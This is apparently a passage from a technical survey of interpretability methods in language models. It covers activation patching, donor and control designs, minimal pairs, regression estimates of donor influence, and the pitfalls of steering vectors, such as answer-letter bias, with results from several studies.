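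Patches at a single position often fail in early layers, apparently for the same reason. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) studies instructions not to use a given word. Removing the instruction's influence from one position changed the word's probability by less than 0.01 at every layer up to 17, since later layers could still get the instruction from other positions. At layer 27, the same edit raised the probability by 0.38 in cases where the model had obeyed. In *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a learned prefix changes models' verdicts on syllogisms. For one group of 24 cases in Gemma, copying every prompt token's state from the run without the prefix restored 0.786 of the original margin, while copying only the state at the answer position restored 0.012.

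A mixed state can even produce a more extreme output than either of the runs it comes from. *Represented but misread* (2026) swaps activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version. When the fine-tuned model's states were inserted at layer 12, the base model's score fell to −0.48, although the fine-tuned model itself scored only −0.04. The two models have different weights, so the inserted states can be incompatible with the rest of the network in more ways than when both runs use the same model.

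Patching more positions removes the conflict, but patching enough of them guarantees the donor's answer, which makes the test uninformative. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) proves this for two prompts of equal length that differ at only a few tokens. Suppose a researcher replaces the keys and values at those tokens, which are what attention reads from them, with the donor's at every layer. All other positions start out identical in the two runs and receive the same information at each layer as in the donor run, so the final answer must be the donor's. This would be true even of an untrained network. Only a partial patch, such as one limited to a band of layers, can show where the model uses the information.

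### Heads that pass three tests and fail a fourth

Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, shows how easily a content mismatch can be mistaken for a transferred computation. The study covers the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on five families of short problems: arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times. Quirke ran four tests on attention heads.

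The first was necessity, which Quirke tested by setting each head's output to zero and looking for heads whose loss hurt one family more than the others. With a factual-recall family added for comparison, 13 of the 18 combinations of model and family had a cleanly selective set of five heads. The second was decodability, meaning whether a simple classifier could read task information from the heads' activations. The classifier identified the problem family with an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.93. The third was same-prompt repair, in which Quirke removed a head and then restored its own activation on either the prompt's tokens or the answer's.

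Qwen's results on clock-time problems were strong on all three measures. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 in any other problem family. Restoring the leading head on the prompt's tokens reversed 82% of the damage from removing it, compared with 6% when it was restored on the answer's tokens. One could read these results as evidence that this head carries the requested operation from the prompt to the answer.

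The fourth test was cross-prompt transfer. Quirke replaced the head's output on a subtraction problem ("What time is it 3 hours before...") with its output on a matching addition problem. The log-probability of the donor's answer rose by 1.209. Three control donors help to interpret that number:

- A **same-computation donor** asks for the same operation as the recipient but differs in context or wording. It has no new operation to transfer, so any effect must come from something else.
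- A **same-answer donor** asks for a different operation but has the same answer as the recipient. It shows how much the output moves through content linked to the answer.
- A **same-prompt donor** is the recipient itself. Pasting in its own activation should change nothing, which checks the code but can't show whether a foreign activation is disruptive.

The same-computation donor raised the donor answer's log-probability by 1.338, more than the addition donor did. It also lowered the share of problems on which the correct answer ranked first from 0.625 to 0.500. Unrelated candidates, including impossible times, moved along with the donor's answer. Quirke concludes that the patch carried broad context from the donor prompt rather than the operation of addition.

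Other combinations failed in different ways. The table shows the change in the log-probability of the donor's answer.

| Model and family | Heads patched | Change | Reason it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | leading head | +1.209 | same-computation donor gives +1.338 |
| Qwen, times | top five | +1.328 | same-computation donor gives +1.600 |
| Llama, digits | third-ranked head | +0.001 | no effect |
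| Llama, comparisons | second-ranked head | −0.210 | wrong direction |
| Mistral, dates | leading head | +0.001 | no effect |
| Mistral, comparisons | leading head | +0.126 | same-computation donor moves the margin as far |

Quirke also required the patch to change which answer ranked first. One set of directions within a Qwen head failed this test. Adding its contribution at a later layer raised the donor answer's log-probability by up to 0.222, and the effect grew steadily with the strength of the addition. But it did not change the top answer on any of ten problems chosen because the model was nearly undecided, and same-answer donors could have effects of similar size.

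To check that the method could produce a positive result, Quirke added a function vector to Qwen's residual stream on comparison problems that did not specify which comparison to make. The success rate rose from 0.267 to 0.800. When the prompt contained an explicit request for the opposite comparison, the same vector left the rate at 0.00. The head patches had to overcome such a request, so the control worked only on an easier task than the one they failed. The control also adds a vector to the residual stream, whereas the head patches replace head outputs.

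Quirke overrode an explicitly requested operation in one case, a tiny transformer trained to add and subtract. Only one of three training runs produced a strong, compact internal state for the operation. In that run, adding the corresponding direction made the model follow the other operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random vector of the same length. In Qwen, a similar direction for problems such as (a + b) × c never produced the other operation's answer in 32 attempts each way. The true rate is therefore below about 11% each way with 95% confidence, although one way the edit barely affected the output.

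Quirke sets out the limits of the head-transfer study. The full set of controls covers only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation family. Each family has 25 problems in fixed templates, and the older head-transfer results lack complete confidence intervals, so the gap between 1.209 and 1.338 may be noise. The argument depends only on the control being about as large. The transfer tests also didn't cover MLPs or larger groups of heads working together. The tests show that the first three kinds of evidence don't imply the fourth, but they leave open whether a transferable state exists elsewhere in these models.

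### Minimal pairs

The main remedy for content mismatch is a minimal pair, which is a donor and a recipient that differ only in the variable under test. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of two unfinished sentences about the Colosseum, one that calls for its city and one that calls for its country. *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) applies this comparison systematically to a transformer whose inputs have three variables, N, B and D. The researchers patched the information passing along one attention route, and the answer moved towards the donor's only when the donor differed in D. This result is hard to attribute to general disruption, because donors that differed in N or B also supplied foreign activations at the same site.

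A donor activation can also carry the answer's position. In "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", the answer is "Mary", the second name. Ending the donor with "Mary gave a bottle of milk to" changes the answer to "John", but also makes it the first name. Heimersheim and Nanda's alternative swaps the opening names too, giving "Mary and John went to the store. Mary gave a bottle of milk to". The answer is then "John" but is still the second name. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) similarly uses one set of donors that swaps the answer's letter and another that swaps its content.

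Matching also covers words that seem incidental. Every version of Mazaheri's prompt includes the table of languages and letters, even when the question doesn't need it, because otherwise the correct language's name would appear in only some prompts. Deliberately breaking the match inflated by 26% a measure of how strongly the model represented the language.

Causal tracing used random noise instead of a second prompt. In 2023, Zhang and Nanda compared this method with swapping the subject for a similar one of equal token length. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching middle-layer MLPs was two to five times higher with noise, so the choice of corruption changed how localised the facts appeared to be.

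Their tests on name prompts suggest why. On ordinary prompts, the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the answer gave the correct name an average of 58% of their attention. Swapping in a different name redirected that attention to the new answer. Noise split it between the two names, 26% to 21%, and restoring the heads that normally guide the copying did not fully repair the pattern. Zhang and Nanda recommended swaps wherever possible, and noise only when no suitable replacement of equal length exists. In 2024, Heimersheim and Nanda also preferred a second prompt to noise, adding that slightly weaker noise could let the model recover the right answer by itself.

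That advice has since become standard practice. The benchmark behind *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) supplies a fixed counterfactual input for every example, so that all methods are compared on the same inputs. The choice of counterfactual still matters, though sometimes less than the early results suggested. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) tried four kinds of counterfactual in protein language models, which process amino-acid sequences. All four recovered the same core mechanism, but one did so with fewer components.

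### What a minimal pair cannot match

Some comparisons can't use prompts of equal length, and each of the following workarounds removes one mismatch but leaves another. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts with and without cues about the user's identity, and patches only the last token because the earlier ones don't line up. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives both prompts the same fixed response and matches positions within it. In the syllogism study, the learned prefix shifts every later token to a later position, so the researchers pair tokens by content even though their positions differ.

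Close matching also hides components that respond the same way to both prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that distinguish the two people, but not those that recognise a political leader or signal that the answer should be a country. Results also depend on which token changes. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the repeated name in the store sentences, they detected one of the three main heads that copy the answer. When they changed the two names in the opening clause instead, they detected all three with almost every method they tried.

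The answer is the hardest thing to match because it normally depends on the variable under test. The donor prompt 4 + 5 and the recipient prompt 4 × 5 differ in one symbol, but their answers are 9 and 20. By the late layers, the donor's activation carries the 9 as well as the operation. Using 3 × 3 as the recipient makes the answers equal but changes the numbers. Except in rare cases such as 2 + 2 and 2 × 2, an arithmetic donor with a different operation can't match both the recipient's numbers and its answer. Quirke uses several donors that each match something different. Variengien and Winsor avoid the problem, as does Mazaheri, by choosing prompts in which a transferred variable leads to an answer that neither prompt would produce by itself.

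Even with carefully matched prompts, the result can depend on which donor is paired with which recipient. Mazaheri repeated one experiment on 42 components with four random pairings of the same kind of prompts. Significant effects appeared in 21, 19, 15 and 23 components, but only 14 components were significant in all four runs. Almost all the components that were significant in only some runs were individual attention heads with small effects.

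## How can a patching result be told apart from general disruption?

Careful matching limits what a patch can introduce, but it doesn't rule out disruption. To test for disruption, researchers repeat the patch at the same site with a control donor, an activation that should disturb the model to a similar degree but lacks the information under test. If the control changes the output as much as the real donor did, the effect comes from general disruption or from something the two donors share. No control rules out every alternative explanation, and every control is more informative when the researcher measures the right outcome.

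### Losing one answer and gaining another

In the Paris and Rome example, damage alone moved the margin halfway to the donor's because there were only two candidate answers. With thirty candidates, damage would rarely put the donor's answer first, unless the model tends to give that answer when it is uncertain. Movement towards the donor's specific answer is therefore stronger evidence of transfer than loss of the recipient's answer, and this evidence gets stronger as the number of candidates grows.

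The word-redefinition experiment in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* measures the two outcomes separately. In one prompt, "small" is defined as "big", and the model must give a synonym of "small". The correct answer under the new definition is "big", but the word's usual meaning favours "tiny". The donor is a neutral prompt that gives the same definition to a bland word such as "item". The patch covers three positions: the defined word, its definition and the later query word. The table shows the average change in each answer's logit in Gemma-2-2B when the patched activations come from the matching test item or from a different one, such as "hot" defined as "cold".

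| Source of the three activations | Newly defined answer | Familiar answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the matching item | +0.17 | −3.72 | +3.89 |
| Definition from a different item | −8.04 | −6.02 | −2.03 |
| All from a different item | −7.95 | −5.81 | −2.14 |

The mismatched patches would look more successful than the matched one if judged only by the fall in the familiar answer. But their margins fell, in this model and in the other four tested.

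A different-item donor tests whether any donor of the same type would work as well. Swapping only the definition's activation reduced recovery in all 142 combinations of item and model. When all three activations came from other items, none of 50 random pairings per model produced a positive average recovery. But the other item usually has a different target word. For example, the swap inserts an activation for "cold" where the prompt has "big", so it can't show whether recovery depends on the link between "small" and "big" or only on the word "big". A donor with the same target but a different defined word would distinguish these possibilities, but the study did not include one.

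*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas, 2026) measured both loss and success on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The model solved a problem step by step in the donor run and was told to give only the final number in the recipient run. The team copied the activation at one reasoning token from the donor run into the last position of the recipient's prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue.

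Their measure of loss, which they call the patch effect, uses the probability of the recipient's original answer:

patch effect = (probability before − probability after) ÷ probability after

A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 gives a value of 17. The patch effect was high for every kind of reasoning token, but the share of patches that led to the correct answer varied much more. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, that share was 41.8% for verbs and 13.2% for the numbers used in a calculation. Most patches therefore removed the original answer without producing the correct one.

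A correct answer after patching does not establish that the patch carried any part of the solution, because the recipient's prompt still contains the problem. LLaMA answered 8.7% of problems correctly when told to answer directly and 84.6% when allowed to reason. Patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model then wrote out full reasoning, and 10.8% of the time when it gave only a final answer. A patch could therefore succeed just by stopping the model from following the instruction to omit its steps. Using a donor from the reasoning for a different problem would test this. If that worked as well, the patch would be transferring a way of answering rather than a solution.

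### Zero vectors and unrelated donors

The simplest controls test whether patching any other vector into the same site would have the same effect. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used two such controls to study rhyme. They gave a model the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and let it write the second. They then replaced the activation at "fright" with one from a run in which the line ended in "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with "fear". In one successful case, the model continued "and hoped that someone would appear".

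For this pair of words, patching at the best layer produced the donor's rhyme at a rate of 0.96 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.90 in Qwen3-32B. One control replaced the activation with zeros, and the other replaced it with an activation from the same position in an unrelated sentence about sunny weather and singing birds. Both gave rates near zero at every layer, with confidence intervals never above 0.17, so overwriting the activation was not enough by itself to produce the donor's rhyme.

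The contrast is large, but the test was easy to pass, because there are many possible rhymes and a disrupted model would seldom produce the donor's by accident. The zero vector is also an unusual state. It gives normalisation no direction to preserve, so the next block receives an input unlike any it gets from an ordinary token.

An unrelated donor has a different weakness. It differs from the real donor in many ways at once. The weather sentence has a different last word, topic and grammar, and it isn't part of a poem. If the real donor works and the unrelated one fails, the control shows that the real donor's content matters, but any of these differences could be responsible.

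The choice of real donors can make some alternative explanations less likely. Ma and Rui's pairs are mostly close in meaning, such as "doom" and "dread" or "grief" and "pain", so a change of topic is an unlikely explanation. But these pairs don't distinguish a transferred rhyme from a transferred word, because patching the activation at "fear" in an early layer is close to editing the word in the text.

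The two controls also cover only the last word of the line. The paper's main claim concerns the line break after it, so other controls are needed to show that the result there isn't disruption. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the line break at layer 33 produced the donor's rhyme at a rate of 0.63, averaged over five word pairs. The other models showed almost no effect there. Ma and Rui conclude that this one model moves the rhyme information to the line break before writing the second line.

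### Random vectors of the donor's length

Zeros and unrelated activations can differ from the real donor in length as well as content. Mehrafarin and colleagues removed the difference in length by rotating the donor's activation towards a random direction:

control = donor's length × (α × donor's direction + √(1 − α²) × random direction)

The random direction is perpendicular to the donor activation, so α is the cosine similarity between the control and the donor activation. At α = 1 the control is the donor activation itself, and at α = 0 it is a random vector of the same length. This control was applied to LLaMA on 100 problems.

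| Cosine similarity to the donor | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patches giving the correct answer | 100% | 82.5% | 67.0% | 33.3% | 20.7% |

The team tested only patches that had already succeeded, about 65,000 in all, so the 100% success rate was guaranteed. The results therefore don't fully support the team's conclusion that generic perturbation accounts for about a fifth of the effect and the donor's content for the rest.

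Testing random vectors only on patches that have already succeeded makes a vector's content seem to matter more than it does. Similarly, if someone tosses 100 coins and retosses only the 50 or so that land heads, the share of heads falls from 100% to about 50%, although the coins have not changed. In LLaMA, roughly a quarter of all patches succeeded. If every vector had the same chance of success at a given site, random vectors would succeed on about a quarter of the selected patches, or more, since selection favours easy problems. They succeeded on 20.7%, which suggests that content contributes something, but the gap is much smaller than the fall from 100% implies.

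The steady decline in the table doesn't rule out general disruption either, because similar vectors tend to produce similar outputs whatever they encode. Mehrafarin and colleagues left out the failed patches because random vectors could turn some of them into successes by chance. A disruption control needs to estimate how often that happens. Running real donors and random vectors on the same unselected set of sites would give two directly comparable rates.

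The number of attempts also matters. At least one patch gave the correct answer for 99.5% of LLaMA's problems, but the team tried a patch at every reasoning token in about half the layers. In the control sample, this produced about 650 successful patches per problem. With so many attempts, even a disturbance that rarely worked could succeed at least once on most problems.

A random control vector with the same length as the donor's activation can change the recipient's activation much more than the real patch does. Suppose the recipient's and donor's activations both have length 10 and a cosine similarity of 0.8. Replacing the recipient's activation with the donor's moves it by 6.3 units, while replacing it with a random vector of length 10 perpendicular to it moves it by 14.1. The control may then fail to reproduce the patch's effect because the larger change breaks the computation, rather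 than because the vector lacks the right content.

The alternative is to compare the edit with a random change of the same size. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) does this for a different edit, which keeps only the dominant patterns across a layer's token positions. Its controls use random projections or Gaussian noise that alter the activations by the same total amount as the edit, for each prompt and layer. In patching, a researcher could add a random vector with the same length as the difference between the donor and recipient activations.

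### Donors that differ in one respect

Several minimal pairs can serve as controls for one another. In the three-variable task from *Represented Is Not Computed*, a model receives a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and outputs the digit at that position when N is written in base B. For 255 in base 16, the answer is 15 at positions 0 and 1, and 0 at position 2. The researchers trained three small transformers on this task, which averaged 99.83% accuracy on held-out combinations of number and base.

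In every layer, the researchers patched what the answer positions read through attention from the token that gives D. This token comes after N and B, so its activation could combine all three, and a linear readout could recover N ÷ B^D from it very accurately. Each recipient had three donors, each of which differed from it in one variable and had a different correct answer.

| Variable that differs in the donor | Outputs matching the recipient's answer | Outputs matching the donor's answer |
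|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The D donor alone could not distinguish a transferred variable from a copied answer, because it shares the recipient's N and B and both would give the same output. The other two donors also had different answers, but the model did not produce them, as it would have if the route carried finished answers. Together, the three donors therefore rule out answer copying as well as general disruption.

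The comparison doesn't control for the size of the change to the activation. Changing D probably alters the activation more, because it changes the token at the patched position. But a larger disturbance would not explain an almost perfect match to the donor's answer. The result applies to this one route in a small model, and doesn't show what a patch of the whole residual stream would transfer.

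The same study also measures disruption directly, by counting the outputs that match neither answer. When the researchers patched only layer 1, using donors that differed in D, 67.6% of outputs matched the donor's answer, 25.1% matched the recipient's, and 7.3% matched neither. A margin between the two answers would not show how many outputs fall in this third group.

A donor can also keep the tested variable and change everything around it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) used three-token patterns of arbitrary words. The third token repeats the first under the ABA rule and the second under the ABB rule. Gemma 2-2B completed 16.5% of new patterns correctly with one example of ABA and 99% with ten. Wessel copied the outputs of selected attention heads from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one.

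The matched donor used the recipient's own tokens, so it had the same answer, and accuracy could have risen because the patch copied that answer. The shuffled-token control removes this possibility because it followed the same rule with entirely different tokens. Wessel applied this control to the heads thought to carry the rule. The table gives accuracy on ABA with one example, over 200 prompts per model.

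| Model | Unpatched | Rule heads, matched donor | Rule heads, shuffled tokens | All circuit heads, matched donor | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B | 16.5% | 70.5% | 54.0% | 87.5% | 9.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 59.5% | 83.0% | 83.0% | 94.5% | 66.5% |
| Qwen 3-4B | 27.0% | 82.5% | 56.0% | 95.5% | 30.0% |

Changing every token made no difference in Llama. The shuffled donors kept 69% of the gain in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. So at least half of the gain from these heads doesn't depend on the donor's particular tokens, though some of it does in Gemma and Qwen.

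Besides the rule, a shuffled donor and a matched one share a format and have ten examples each, so the patch might transfer a general tendency to repeat an earlier token. Wessel's prompts with no examples help to test this because the recipient, which contains only two tokens and a gap, is identical under both rules. In Gemma, matched ABA donors led the model to follow ABA in 56.0% of cases, and matched ABB donors led it to follow ABB in 72.5%. These rates add up to more than 100%, which would be impossible if both kinds of donor affected the same prompt in the same way. The donors must have carried something specific to each rule or its answer.

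Patching shuffled donors into the rule heads alone raised the two rates from 1.0% and 7.5% to 23.0% and 36.5%. But the patched rates sum to less than 100%, so a general tendency to repeat one of the two tokens could produce both. A shuffled donor that followed the opposite rule from the one under test would be a sharper check. If it raised accuracy just as much, the patch would not be transferring the rule.

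### Changing the site or the recipient

The last column of Wessel's table keeps the donor constant and changes the site, patching activations from the same ten-example prompts into randomly chosen heads outside the circuit. This lowered accuracy in Gemma but raised it by seven points in Llama and three in Qwen. Because patching arbitrary heads can itself change accuracy in either direction, the unpatched run is not an adequate baseline. In Gemma, the 87.5% accuracy from patching the circuit heads should be compared with the 9.0% from patching random heads.

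Random heads are still an imperfect match. Wessel selected the circuit heads for their large effects, while a random head may contribute little to the output in any circumstances. A random set can therefore fail to produce the same effect only because it disturbs the model less.

Ma and Rui used the same kind of control for their claim about the line break. They identified five attention heads in Gemma-3-27B that carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching only that pathway gave the donor's rhyme at a rate of 0.57, about 90% of the best result from patching the whole residual stream at the line break. Patching random sets of heads produced no donor rhymes, and patching the comma just before the line break had almost no effect. Ma and Rui ran the zero-vector and unrelated-sentence controls only at the last word, so the evidence against disruption at the line break comes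 from these results.

A researcher can instead put the same donor into a recipient that it should not affect. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) studied questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models recommend walking because the distance is short, although the car has to be there.

The team built a donor prompt that stated the requirement outright. They copied the activation at its last token into two recipient prompts, the original question and a version altered so that the requirement no longer applied. They measured the margin between the correct answer and the tempting shortcut in nats (units of natural-log probability), averaged over 100 scenarios.

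| Model and recipient | Margin before | Margin after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, requirement applies | +1.40 | +7.78 | +6.38 |
| Qwen3-14B, requirement removed | +1.66 | +0.82 | −0.84 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, requirement applies | +0.49 | +0.42 | −0.07 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, requirement removed | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.03 |

The patch's effect depended strongly on which of the two Qwen recipients received it. This makes answer copying less likely, because a patch that installed the donor's answer regardless of context would have had a large effect on both. It also makes generic disruption less likely, because a generic disturbance should not help so much more in one context than in the other.

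The second Qwen result is only partly reassuring. A change of −0.84 nats is small next to +6.38 and within the 1-nat limit the team set in advance, but it halves the second recipient's starting margin. The donor also resembles the first recipient more closely, differing by only one added sentence, so some of the selectivity could reflect a better match in wording. Li and colleagues mention a control with shuffled donors that would help here, but they report no result for it.

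The null result in GPT-OSS-20B can't show that the model leaves the requirement unused, because the paper does not give the donor's margin. If the donor's margin was close to the recipient's, the patch had nothing to transfer, and the recipient's margin would stay the same even if the model used the information. Later layers could also have undone the patch, although few remain after layer 20 of 24. The team interprets the result as evidence that the model represents the requirement without using it. A classifier could detect from the same layer, with 88% accuracy, whether the requirement applied, which supports the first part of that interpretation but not the second.

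### Estimating the donor's share of the output

The experiments so far all compare one patch with another. Regression can instead estimate, across many pairs, how strongly the edited output follows the donor and the recipient. *Subliminal Prompting Beyond Static Geometry* (Velmurugan, 2026) uses regression to study how a number mentioned in a prompt affects a model's choice of animal. The model receives a system prompt saying that it loves a certain number, then completes the sentence "My favorite animal is the". Different numbers make different animals slightly more likely.

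Velmurugan formed 128 pairs from 256 numbers and used each pair in both directions. At five depths, he replaced the activation at the last position with the one from the other prompt. For each of 18 animals, the score was that animal's logit minus the average logit of the other 17. The regression is

edited score = constant + β × donor's score + γ × recipient's score + error

Here β measures how closely the edited output follows the donor when the recipient's score is held fixed, and γ measures how closely it follows the recipient when the donor's score is held fixed. If the patch has no effect, β is 0 and γ is 1. If the patch fully replaces the recipient's information with the donor's, β is 1 and γ is 0. If it destroys the recipient's information without supplying anything relevant, both are 0. A single number, such as the fraction recovered, doesn't separate these cases as clearly.

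| Relative depth | 8B donor (β) | 8B recipient (γ) | 70B donor (β) | 70B recipient (γ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 0.50 | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 0.75 | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 0.90 | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 0.97 | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

Halfway through the network, the output of Llama-3.1-70B already followed the donor, while that of Llama-3.1-8B still followed the recipient. In every row, each model's two coefficients add up to between 0.96 and 1.03. The donor's influence therefore grew by about as much as the recipient's shrank, which suggests little systematic loss of information. A disturbance that only added random noise to the scores would appear in the error term rather than the coefficients.

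When Velmurugan assigned each patch a donor score from the wrong number, β fell close to zero at every depth. With the donor's score for the wrong animal, β averaged at most 0.015 across depths, compared with 0.254 and 0.540 for the correct animal in the two models. Patching an activation into its own run changed nothing.

The first of these checks had already exposed a fault in an earlier method, which subtracted the recipient's score instead of including it in the regression. The donor and outcome terms then both contained the recipient's score, so they were correlated even when the donors were wrong. A simple case shows how large this error can be. Suppose the donor's, recipient's and edited scores are all independent and equally variable, so that the patch transfers nothing. Regressing (edited − recipient) on (donor − recipient) gives

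slope = variance of recipient ÷ (variance of donor + variance of recipient) = 0.5

A patch that only scrambled the output would therefore appear to transfer half the donor's effect. In the regression with separate terms, β would be 0.

A high β shows that the output follows the donor, but not which part of the donor's activation is responsible. Near the end of the network, the upcoming prediction dominates the activation, so β approaches 1 for almost any content. The difference between the two models at half depth is therefore more informative than the near-perfect transfer at the end.

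### What each control leaves open

The table lists these controls along with Quirke's same-computation, same-answer and same-prompt donors. Many of them take little extra work, because different-item and wrongly paired donors reuse activations that the researcher has already recorded.

| Control | Explanation it removes | Explanation it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient's own activation | Faulty patching code | Disruption by any foreign activation |
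| Zero vector | Loss of the original activation | Anything that an ordinary activation carries |
| Unrelated donor | Any ordinary activation has the same effect | Topic, wording, format, task or answer |
| Random vector of the donor's length | The vector's length | A different size of change, or an unnatural state |
| Donors differing in one variable each | Disruption, and copying if every donor's answer differs | Unequal sizes of change |
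| Same-computation donor | The effect needs no change of operation | Answer-linked content |
| Same-answer donor | The effect comes from answer-linked content | Other differences in context |
| Shuffled-token donor | Copying of particular tokens | Shared format or number of examples |
| Different-item donor | Any donor of the same type has the same effect | Which of the item's features matters |
| Random heads or another position | Patching anywhere has the same effect | Control sites that matter less to the output |
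| Same donor in a recipient it should not affect | A fixed answer, whatever the context | A closer match with one recipient |
| Wrongly paired donors in a regression | A correlation created by the calculation | Which part of the donor matters |

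## What else does an added direction do besides changing the intended variable?

Adding a direction leaves the recipient's activation in place, so it doesn't import a donor's topic or wording, but the vector can carry unwanted content of its own. The toy vector *v* = (2, 0.5, 0), for instance, kept a small topic component. Averaging cancels only differences that vary from pair to pair, so any difference that recurs in every pair, such as prompt length, answer format or the letter of the correct option, remains in full.

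### Meaning or answer letter

Multiple-choice prompts can easily create this problem. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* tests for it with NormBank, a dataset that labels behaviour in a given context as taboo, normal or expected. The contrast pairs keep the setting and the behaviour the same. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected of a chef but taboo for an engineer. Every prompt used to compute the direction lists A as taboo, B as normal and C as expected. Just before answering, the model leans towards C on the "expected" prompts and towards A on the "taboo" prompts. The average difference in activations between the two sets could therefore encode "expected rather than taboo", "C rather than A", or both.

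The cross-encoding test separates these possibilities by changing the letters after the direction is final:

1. Build the direction with the original letters, and fix its layer, position and strength.
2. Reassign the letters on new scenarios, for instance A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal.
3. Add the unchanged direction just before the answer and record the model's score for each letter.
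4. Compute two margins from those scores. The meaning margin is now A minus B, the letters that currently stand for expected and taboo. The old-letter margin is still C minus A.

The meaning margin should rise if the direction encodes the judgement, and the old-letter margin should rise if it encodes the letters. The table shows the average change in each margin, in log-probability, over four models and three pairs of labels, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

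| Meaning of A / B / C | Old-letter margin | Meaning margin |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | +4.63 | +4.63 |
| expected / taboo / normal | +3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal / expected / taboo | +3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal / taboo / expected | +3.56 | +0.56 |
| taboo / expected / normal | +4.13 | +2.18 |
| expected / normal / taboo | +3.19 | +0.02 |

Under the original letters the two margins are identical, so the usual evaluation could not have revealed the problem. Under every other assignment, the margin for the old letters rose more than the margin for the intended meaning. The direction probably carries some meaning as well. If it had only raised one old letter and lowered another by the same amount, the meaning margin would have changed by about −1.5 in the second and third rows, where all three letters have moved. The actual changes were smaller.

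Because A was always the top option, "C" might also have meant "the bottom row". The researchers therefore repeated the test with the options in every order and with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 as labels, counting C, Z and 3 as equivalent. The old label had a larger effect than the old row in all four models. It had 2.5 to 7 times the effect of the meaning in Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen2.5-7B the meaning had the larger effect (2.20 against 1.55). In Mistral, the old-label effect fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits, which means much of the effect was specific to the letters A, B and C.

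The effect of an added direction also depends on the layer. With vectors of equal length, steering halfway through the network raised the probability margin for the meaning by 0.126 and for the old letters by 0.065. At three-quarters depth, the old-letter margin rose by 0.215 and the meaning margin barely moved. Late activations carry the upcoming answer, which contaminates an average direction just as it contaminates a late patch. This may partly explain why steering favoured the meaning under all five reassignments on another dataset, which asks whether actions are bad, ok or good, since three of the four models received the vector at an earlier layer in that test.

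The effect of copying the donor's full activation also depends on the answer format. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026), copying the residual stream produced the donor's choice in 75.3% of cases when both prompts used the original labels. When the recipient's options were digits, the rate was 7.3%, below the 32% rate with no edit.

Matching the scenarios could not prevent the letter problem, because the letters still varied with the labels. Researchers can balance the letters by building a direction under each of the six assignments of letters to labels and averaging the results. They can also hold back one answer format for testing, or ask for free text. Free-text results can contradict multiple-choice results. When the NormBank team reran the published directions of Panickssery and colleagues on two Llama 2 models, the refusal direction produced a large gain on multiple-choice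 questions but no clear change in open answers. The sycophancy direction lowered the multiple-choice margin by 0.48, yet judges scored the open answers 1.11 points more sycophantic on a ten-point scale. The directions were added at different strengths in the two formats, which may account for some of the disagreement.

### Testing abilities the model already has

A bias toward one label can look like better reasoning. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) studied a version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that always answered "entailment" when asked whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. For instance, it answered that "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". It missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test.

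The steering vector came from the difference between activations on problems the model got right and problems it got wrong. The model gave the same answer every time, so these two groups were also split exactly by true label. When Yuan and Vlachos added the vector only to contradiction problems, accuracy reached 100%, but any vector that forced the answer "contradiction" would achieve that score without any reasoning by the model. When they added the same vector to entailment problems, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, and the model wrongly answered "contradiction" 298 times.

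Yuan and Vlachos turn this comparison into a general test. The researcher finds related problems on which the model already scores at least 95%, adds the vector to all of them, and counts how many new errors use the label that the vector favours. The problems must share the target task's answer labels. Trivia questions would not reveal a bias towards "contradiction", for example, because it is never a candidate answer. The test is better at exposing a false repair than at confirming a real one, because a vector too weak to do anything would also preserve accuracy. To confirm a repair, the researcher must also show that the vector improves the target problems at the same strength, without anyone choosing in advance which problems receive it.

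### One vector for every input

Even a direction free of label bias can work for some inputs and not others. In the toy model, the same vector raised one recipient's output and lowered another's. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) measured how often such reversals occur in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of two-option questions about behaviour and personality. Steering moved about a third of the answers the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets.

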